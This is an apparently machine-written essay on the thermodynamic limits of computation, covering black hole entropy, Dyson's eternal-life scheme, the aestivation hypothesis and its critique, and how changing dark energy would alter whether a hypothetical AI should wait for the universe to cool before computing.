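The first figure is uncertain by about a factor of two. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, repeated the calculation with newer data and got almost the same result for the microwave background. They add that supermassive black holes older than the stars, if any exist, could hold far more entropy than everything in the table.

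Black holes dominate because their entropy grows with the square of their mass:

S = 4πkGM²/ħc

where G is the gravitational constant. Merging two equal black holes therefore doubles their total entropy, if no mass escapes. The matter in the Sun has an entropy of roughly 2 × 10⁵⁸ k, whereas a black hole of the same mass has 10⁷⁷ k. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with the mass of about four million Suns, has 2 × 10⁹⁰ k, more than all the microwave photons in the observable universe. *Biocosmology* (2022) credits the physicist Steven Frautschi with noticing that black holes outweigh radiation in this way. It also suggests that the total may need to rise by a factor of a few, because the black hole in the galaxy M87 is heavier than earlier surveys led astronomers to expect.

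Gravity lets matter gain entropy by collapsing, unlike ink in water, which gains it by spreading out. As a cloud of gas contracts, it heats up and emits radiation, which carries away more entropy than the gas loses by taking up less space. The hot, evenly spread gas of the early universe was close to the highest entropy it could have as a gas, but far below what it could reach by forming stars and black holes. S_max therefore depends on which processes one allows, as it did for the coal in the sealed room.

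Most of the universe's negentropy lies in matter that has not yet fallen into black holes. Egan and Lineweaver estimate that everything inside our horizon has an entropy of about 10¹⁰³ k, far below the horizon's 3 × 10¹²² k. But an AI can't use the difference as 10¹²² bits of negentropy at room temperature. The number is so large because big black holes and the horizon are so cold, and at those temperatures each bit yields very little work. The usable energy is only a fraction of the matter's mass-energy, from the 0.7 per cent that fusing hydrogen releases to the 42 per cent possible with a black hole.

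### Black holes as computers

A black hole is also the densest possible memory, which led Lloyd to ask whether it could compute. A programmer would choose the matter that forms the hole, let the hole process the information, and read the answer from the Hawking radiation it emits as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation preserves the information that fell in. Compressed into a black hole 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, the one-kilogram computer would keep its speed of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second but store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. It would evaporate in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, performing about 10³² operations and releasing as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT.

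For a black hole without spin or charge, the Hawking temperature times the entropy is always half the energy, TS = Mc²/2. Reilly and Lloyd subtract this from the total energy to get a free energy F = Mc² − TS = Mc²/2, and conclude that half of a black hole's energy is available for computing.

Available energy usually means energy that can do work, and Reilly and Lloyd define the work a system can supply as the difference between its free energy and its free energy at equilibrium. A black hole already has the highest entropy its mass allows, so that difference is zero for anyone who doesn't know its exact microscopic state. Their result could apply to a black hole prepared in a known state, but it doesn't mean that an AI could take half of any black hole's energy and run other machines on it.

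They also doubt that anyone could program such a computer. Over its lifetime, a black hole of mass M can perform a number of operations proportional to M⁴, but the number of bits it can store is proportional only to M². To keep errors from filling the memory, the error rate must stay below roughly (m_P/M)², where m_P is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, this means fewer than one error in 10⁷⁶ operations. No part of the answer could come out until halfway through the black hole's life of 2 × 10⁶⁷ years. Decoding the radiation might then take more computation than the black hole had performed. An AI would probably get more use from black holes as sources of power and places to dump heat.

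### What a builder would run into first

If an AI turned half of Mercury, about 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms, into computers around the Sun, inefficient hardware would limit it first. Today's gates would fall far short of the 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second that the Sun could power at 300 kelvin. Once irreversible hardware reached that rate, it could go faster only with a colder radiator or more power. The speed limit for the same material is much higher, at 2 × 10⁶³ operations a second, based on Lloyd's figure of 10⁴⁰ operations a second for each kilogram of ordinary matter.

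The AI could put off erasing unwanted bits by storing them, but it would run out of space within half a minute. At one bit per atom, half of Mercury holds about 3 × 10⁴⁸ bits.

Reversible logic would help far more. With one error in 10¹⁵ operations, the Sun's power would support about 3 × 10⁶⁰ operations a second. The speed of the atoms would matter more than heat only if errors were rarer than about one in 10¹⁸ operations. In practice, heat would limit the machine sooner, because even a reversible step gives off more heat the faster it runs.

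## Would a patient AI wait for the universe to cool?

A joule of waste heat can carry away more erased bits when it is released into a colder sky. The sky cools as the universe expands, so a patient AI might collect energy now and save nearly all of it for the distant future. Physicists disagree about whether this would gain anything. The best answer so far is that the AI should gather matter early and can start using it at once, but should wait before releasing its last waste heat into the sky.

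### Thinking forever on a finite supply

Freeman Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that expands without end. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on its material, so that it could move from flesh into, say, a cloud of charged dust. He also assumed that a copy of a creature with all its energies reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, would have the same experiences at a proportionally slower speed. A creature at temperature T then uses power at the rate

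P = kfQT²

where Q is the entropy it must get rid of for each moment of thought, and f is a constant that sets the moment at one second for a body at 300 kelvin. Dyson put Q at about 10²³ for one person and 10³³ for humanity. Halving the temperature halves both the heat per thought and the number of thoughts per second, so the power falls to a quarter.

Slowing down is not enough. The most heat that a given number of electrons can radiate falls as T³, while the heat the creature produces falls only as T², so below some temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking part of the time but radiating heat all the time. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in inverse proportion to the 3/8 power of the age of the universe. When the universe is a trillion times older than now, the creature lives at about 0.01 kelvin,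 thinks 32,000 times more slowly than we do, and is awake for one hour in 32,000. On average, it takes 32 years to do one second's worth of our thinking. The total amount of thought still grows without limit, while the total energy used stays finite. Dyson calculated that the energy the Sun emits in eight hours could sustain a society as complex as present-day humanity forever.

Astronomers discovered about twenty years later that the expansion is accelerating, which undoes the scheme. Acceleration surrounds every observer with a horizon, and quantum theory predicts that this horizon glows faintly, as a black hole does. The glow has the de Sitter temperature

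T_dS = ħH/2πk

where H is the expansion rate in the far future. This comes to between 2 and 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a typical wavelength of the radiation is about 100 billion light years, several times the distance to the horizon. As Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), no radiator can cool below this temperature without a refrigerator, so the heat per thought has a minimum. At 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, one moment of thought for all humanity takes about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Dyson's eight hours of sunlight would then last for at most 10⁴³ years of thinking, which is an enormous time but a finite one. The horizon's glow can't serve as fuel either, because cooling something enough to absorb it takes more work than the absorbed heat can supply.

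Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and would eventually break while nobody was awake to repair it. A civilization can also collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it must either keep erasing old records or only rearrange them. Dyson answered that analog machines could escape these arguments. He had already suggested storing memories in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which a civilization could measure ever more precisely as the universe grows. But according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), his scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

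### Sleeping through the warm era

Dyson wanted thought to last as long as possible. Sandberg and colleagues asked how to get the most computation from a fixed store of energy, in the same paper that we used for the mass within reach of an expanding AI. They proposed that advanced civilizations spread early, secure their resources and then aestivate, the summer equivalent of hibernating, until the universe has cooled. This would explain why we see none of them.

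The argument uses the Landauer limit, kT ln 2 per bit erased. In the long run, the expansion doubles all lengths every 12 billion years, so the temperature of the microwave background halves in the same time. After about 100 halvings it drops below the de Sitter temperature, and from then on the sky gets no colder. Sandberg and colleagues put this 1.4 trillion years from now, while halvings of exactly 12 billion years give 1.2 trillion. For one kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy (9 × 10¹⁶ joules), the numbers are:

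| Temperature of the heat bath | Heat per bit erased (J) | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K, a warm room | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.1 × 10³⁷ |
| 2.7 K, today's sky | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10³⁹ |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the final sky | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ | 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ |

Waiting therefore multiplies the number of bits that a given amount of energy can erase by 10³⁰. On these figures, using the Earth's mass-energy after the wait would erase about 100 times as many bits as using the mass-energy of the observable universe today. An AI with a large but limited goal could then wait where it is instead of expanding.

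The full multiplier is out of reach in practice, because a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilization that fills a sphere 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years) in radius and radiates from the surface. Even if it used only one watt, it would sit at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten billion billion times hotter than the final sky. Less power means a lower temperature, and the total number of erasures from a fixed store of energy grows as the power to the minus one-quarter. Running 10,000 times more slowly yields ten times as many. They give three cases for a civilization that uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster:

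| Power (W) | Working temperature (K) | Running time (years) | Bits erased | Gain over today's sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 10³³ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| about 10⁻⁷⁵ | about 10⁻³⁰ | over 10¹²⁹ | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

For the first case, the paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures, but its figures for power, temperature and running time imply 2 × 10⁹⁰. That civilization finishes before its protons decay, if protons decay at all. Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic than the third. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, bits flip mainly by quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. In the third case, the civilization would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after every erasure to get rid of the heat. A gain by a factor of a few hundred thousand to a few hundred million is therefore easier to defend than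 one of 10³⁰.

Waiting also requires extraordinary patience, because the number of erasures a joule can power grows by only about six billionths of one per cent a year. An AI should never wait if it discounts the future faster than that, or if its yearly risk of losing its store to accidents or thieves is more than one in 17 billion. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mind running on a computer can stop its clock, so the wait seems to take no time. This deals with impatience but not with theft, and they expect a sleeping civilization to leave automatic guards behind.

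### One bit for one bit

The sharpest criticism came from Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. They argue that erasing information uses up negentropy rather than energy, and that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of information at any temperature.

The gas confined to half a box has 6 × 10²³ bits of negentropy, so it can power 6 × 10²³ erasures whatever the temperature. At 30 kelvin it does only a tenth of the work it does at 300 kelvin, but each erasure also takes a tenth as much energy. The gas draws heat from the bath and the eraser returns the same amount, leaving the bath unchanged.

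An AI can manage without a bath altogether. Suppose it has two equal blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and that warming either by one degree takes 1,000 joules. An engine running between them can power an eraser that puts the entropy of the erased bits into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks are at 250 kelvin. They then hold 446 joules per kelvin more entropy than at the start, which is room for 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in the calculation. For any reservoir,

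bits erased = (S_max − S)/ln 2

with entropy in units of k. This is simply the reservoir's negentropy in bits.

Bennett and colleagues trace the disagreement to a hidden assumption. To get the result that waiting helps, they had to model a very odd reservoir that can do a great deal of work but has too few internal states to take in entropy. All the entropy must therefore go into the sky, and a colder sky takes more of it per joule. Sandberg confirmed that their summary of the argument was fair. But real stars, planets and gas clouds are all far from equilibrium with one another and can take in huge amounts of entropy.

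Using this negentropy early also loses nothing later. The energy stays in the blocks as heat, and the AI can still draw work from that heat once the sky is colder. Letting heat escape into a sky that is still warm does waste the later gain. The three conclude that an AI has no reason to wait unless it controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent heat from leaking between the parts or into the sky, and that matter has reached internal equilibrium.

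### The greedy and the patient

Once both conditions hold, waiting does pay. The AI now has a reservoir at a single temperature T_R, and the only remaining difference it can use is the one between the reservoir and the sky at temperature T. If the reservoir has a constant heat capacity C, the AI can erase at most

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits before the reservoir cools to the temperature of the sky.

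Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy AI, which uses every temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits until the sky stops cooling. If each starts with a block at 300 kelvin with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, the greedy AI immediately runs a heat engine that cools its block to 2.7 kelvin, and erases 1.1 × 10²⁸ bits. It then runs the engine again each time the sky cools by another one per cent. These later rounds, about 6,900 of them, add only a third of one per cent to the total. Both the heat available and the temperature difference shrink with the size of the cooling step, so the yield of each round depends on the square of that step. If the AI acted continuously, the later rounds would yield nothing. The patient AI erases 1.2 × 10⁵⁸ bits in its single round, so Sandberg and colleagues were right about this last stage.

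Even here an AI can postpone the wait. It can build a large, empty, insulated box, which traps some of the sky's radiation at the present temperature. Heat sent into the box instead of the open sky stays under the AI's control, so the AI can reverse the step later. The walls can be made of cold, inert matter that has no other thermodynamic use. More matter lets the AI enclose more of the sky, so it has to start waiting only when there is no matter left to take. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that the cooling sky is an added reason to take over all the matter within reach, including matter with no negentropy left. Both papers recommend early expansion but differ over what to do afterwards.

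Bennett and colleagues leave several problems open. Their model treats the sky as an infinite bath whose only property is its temperature. In the real universe, the photons also thin out, so exchanging heat with the sky takes longer and longer, and a finite region may hold too few of them to act as a bath. If so, neither their conclusions nor those they criticize would hold. They also leave aside how good insulation can be and what happens when the energies involved become small compared with those of single atoms. Even a photon mass far too small to detect would change the physics, because experiments exclude only masses above about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, while the typical thermal energy at 10⁻³¹ kelvin is 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether waiting would be worthwhile even at the last stage in a more realistic model.

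### How much of the case for waiting survives

The reply is convincing as thermodynamics, but it depends on nearly perfect containment. If the final sky allows 10³⁰ times as many erasures per joule as today's, an AI that leaks more than about one part in 10³⁰ of its energy by being active now will lose more than it gains. With the more modest multiplier of 270 million, the tolerable leak is about four parts in a billion. Holding heat until the sky cools that far would be hard. A container holding all the energy that the Sun will release in its life would still have 99 per cent of it after 1.2 trillion years only if it leaked energy at no more than 1/12,000 of the Sun's present output. An AI that doubted its insulation and cared only about its total number of erasures might sensibly stay inactive for now.

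If the AI simply went dormant, though, the stars would keep radiating negentropy that no one could recover. How much this matters depends on the AI's technology. Sandberg and colleagues think it matters little, because a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light and a mature civilization could use the rest. But if fusion were the best energy source available, leaving the stars alone would waste most of the supply, and the AI would want to put them out or surround them with collectors. Either would be easy to see, which weakens aestivation as an explanation for why the sky looks untouched.

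An AI can also find colder surroundings without waiting. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) suggests that computers could migrate to the outskirts of their planetary systems, where objects settle at about 5 to 28 kelvin. Hardware moved from 300 kelvin to 3,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could do about 60 times as many erasures per joule. The trip takes six months at a tenth of the speed of light, whereas the sky needs some 70 billion years to cool by the same factor. However, colder computers need larger radiators, and at 12 kelvin each watt requires 425 square metres. A black hole of a billion solar masses is far colder, at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, and the sky will take more than 500 billion years to get that cold. An AI that could drop its waste heat into such a hole would have more than half of the 30 orders of magnitude today.

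An AI would benefit from running slowly even if it gained nothing by waiting. Slower reversible steps give off less heat, but they leave more time for random errors, which the machine has to erase. If errors arrive at a constant rate, the total heat per step is lowest at the speed where the heat from computing equals the heat from erasing errors. Hanson, in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, concludes that a civilization short of negentropy should run slowly but begin as soon as it can, and that it would have to stay active anyway to watch for attackers. A slow civilization might be almost as hard to see from a distance as a sleeping one.

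### If dark energy changes

All these numbers assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent observations have put that in doubt. In March 2025, the DESI survey used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars to make the largest three-dimensional map of the universe. Combined with other data, the map strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening, although a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards a constant, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) then reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars again suggested that dark energy changes. In November, the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also did not exactly fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

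A team at Yonsei University in Seoul went further in 2025 and suggested that the universe's expansion is not accelerating at all. That seems to have been wrong, according to *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026). So the evidence that the expansion is accelerating now is fairly secure, but whether the acceleration will last is an open question.

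If dark energy fades and the expansion continues, the sky keeps cooling without reaching a minimum temperature. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) treats the horizon as a heat bath and finds that the minimum heat per erasure is proportional to the expansion rate. That minimum stays fixed if dark energy is constant and falls towards zero if dark energy fades. Fading dark energy would therefore remove the obstacle that acceleration poses to Dyson's proposal, but alarm clocks would still break and memory would still be finite. It would also create what Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", in which an AI always gains by waiting a little longer and so never uses its resources. But proton decay or the computer's own heat would eventually end the gain from waiting.

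But the sky would also cool much more slowly. If distances eventually grew only in proportion to time, the sky in 1.4 trillion years would be about 100 times colder than now, instead of 10³⁰ times. It would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years to reach 10⁻⁸ kelvin. So if dark energy fades, the AI could eventually gain more by waiting, but it would have to wait far longer for any given part of that gain.

Waiting too long would be disastrous in a universe that collapses. The sky would cool until the expansion stopped and then heat up again, so an AI should use its stored energy around the turning point. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes such a "Big Crunch" as a remote possibility raised by some of the new data. Dyson also considered this case and found that no finite supply of energy could let a creature think endlessly before the end.

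Dark energy might instead grow stronger and tear everything apart in a "Big Rip". The AI would have to use its energy before then, and the horizon would grow warmer as the expansion sped up. Sandberg and colleagues expect any rip to be so far in the future that waiting would remain worthwhile for a long time.

An AI can gather matter before it knows which of these futures is coming, because stored matter is useful in all of them. It could measure the expansion while it waited and start using the store if the universe stopped cooling. An AI whose goal was linear might wait even if the odds were poor. If it saw only a one-in-a-billion chance that dark energy is constant, and accepted the full multiplier, waiting would still offer 10²¹ times as many erasures on average as using everything today.
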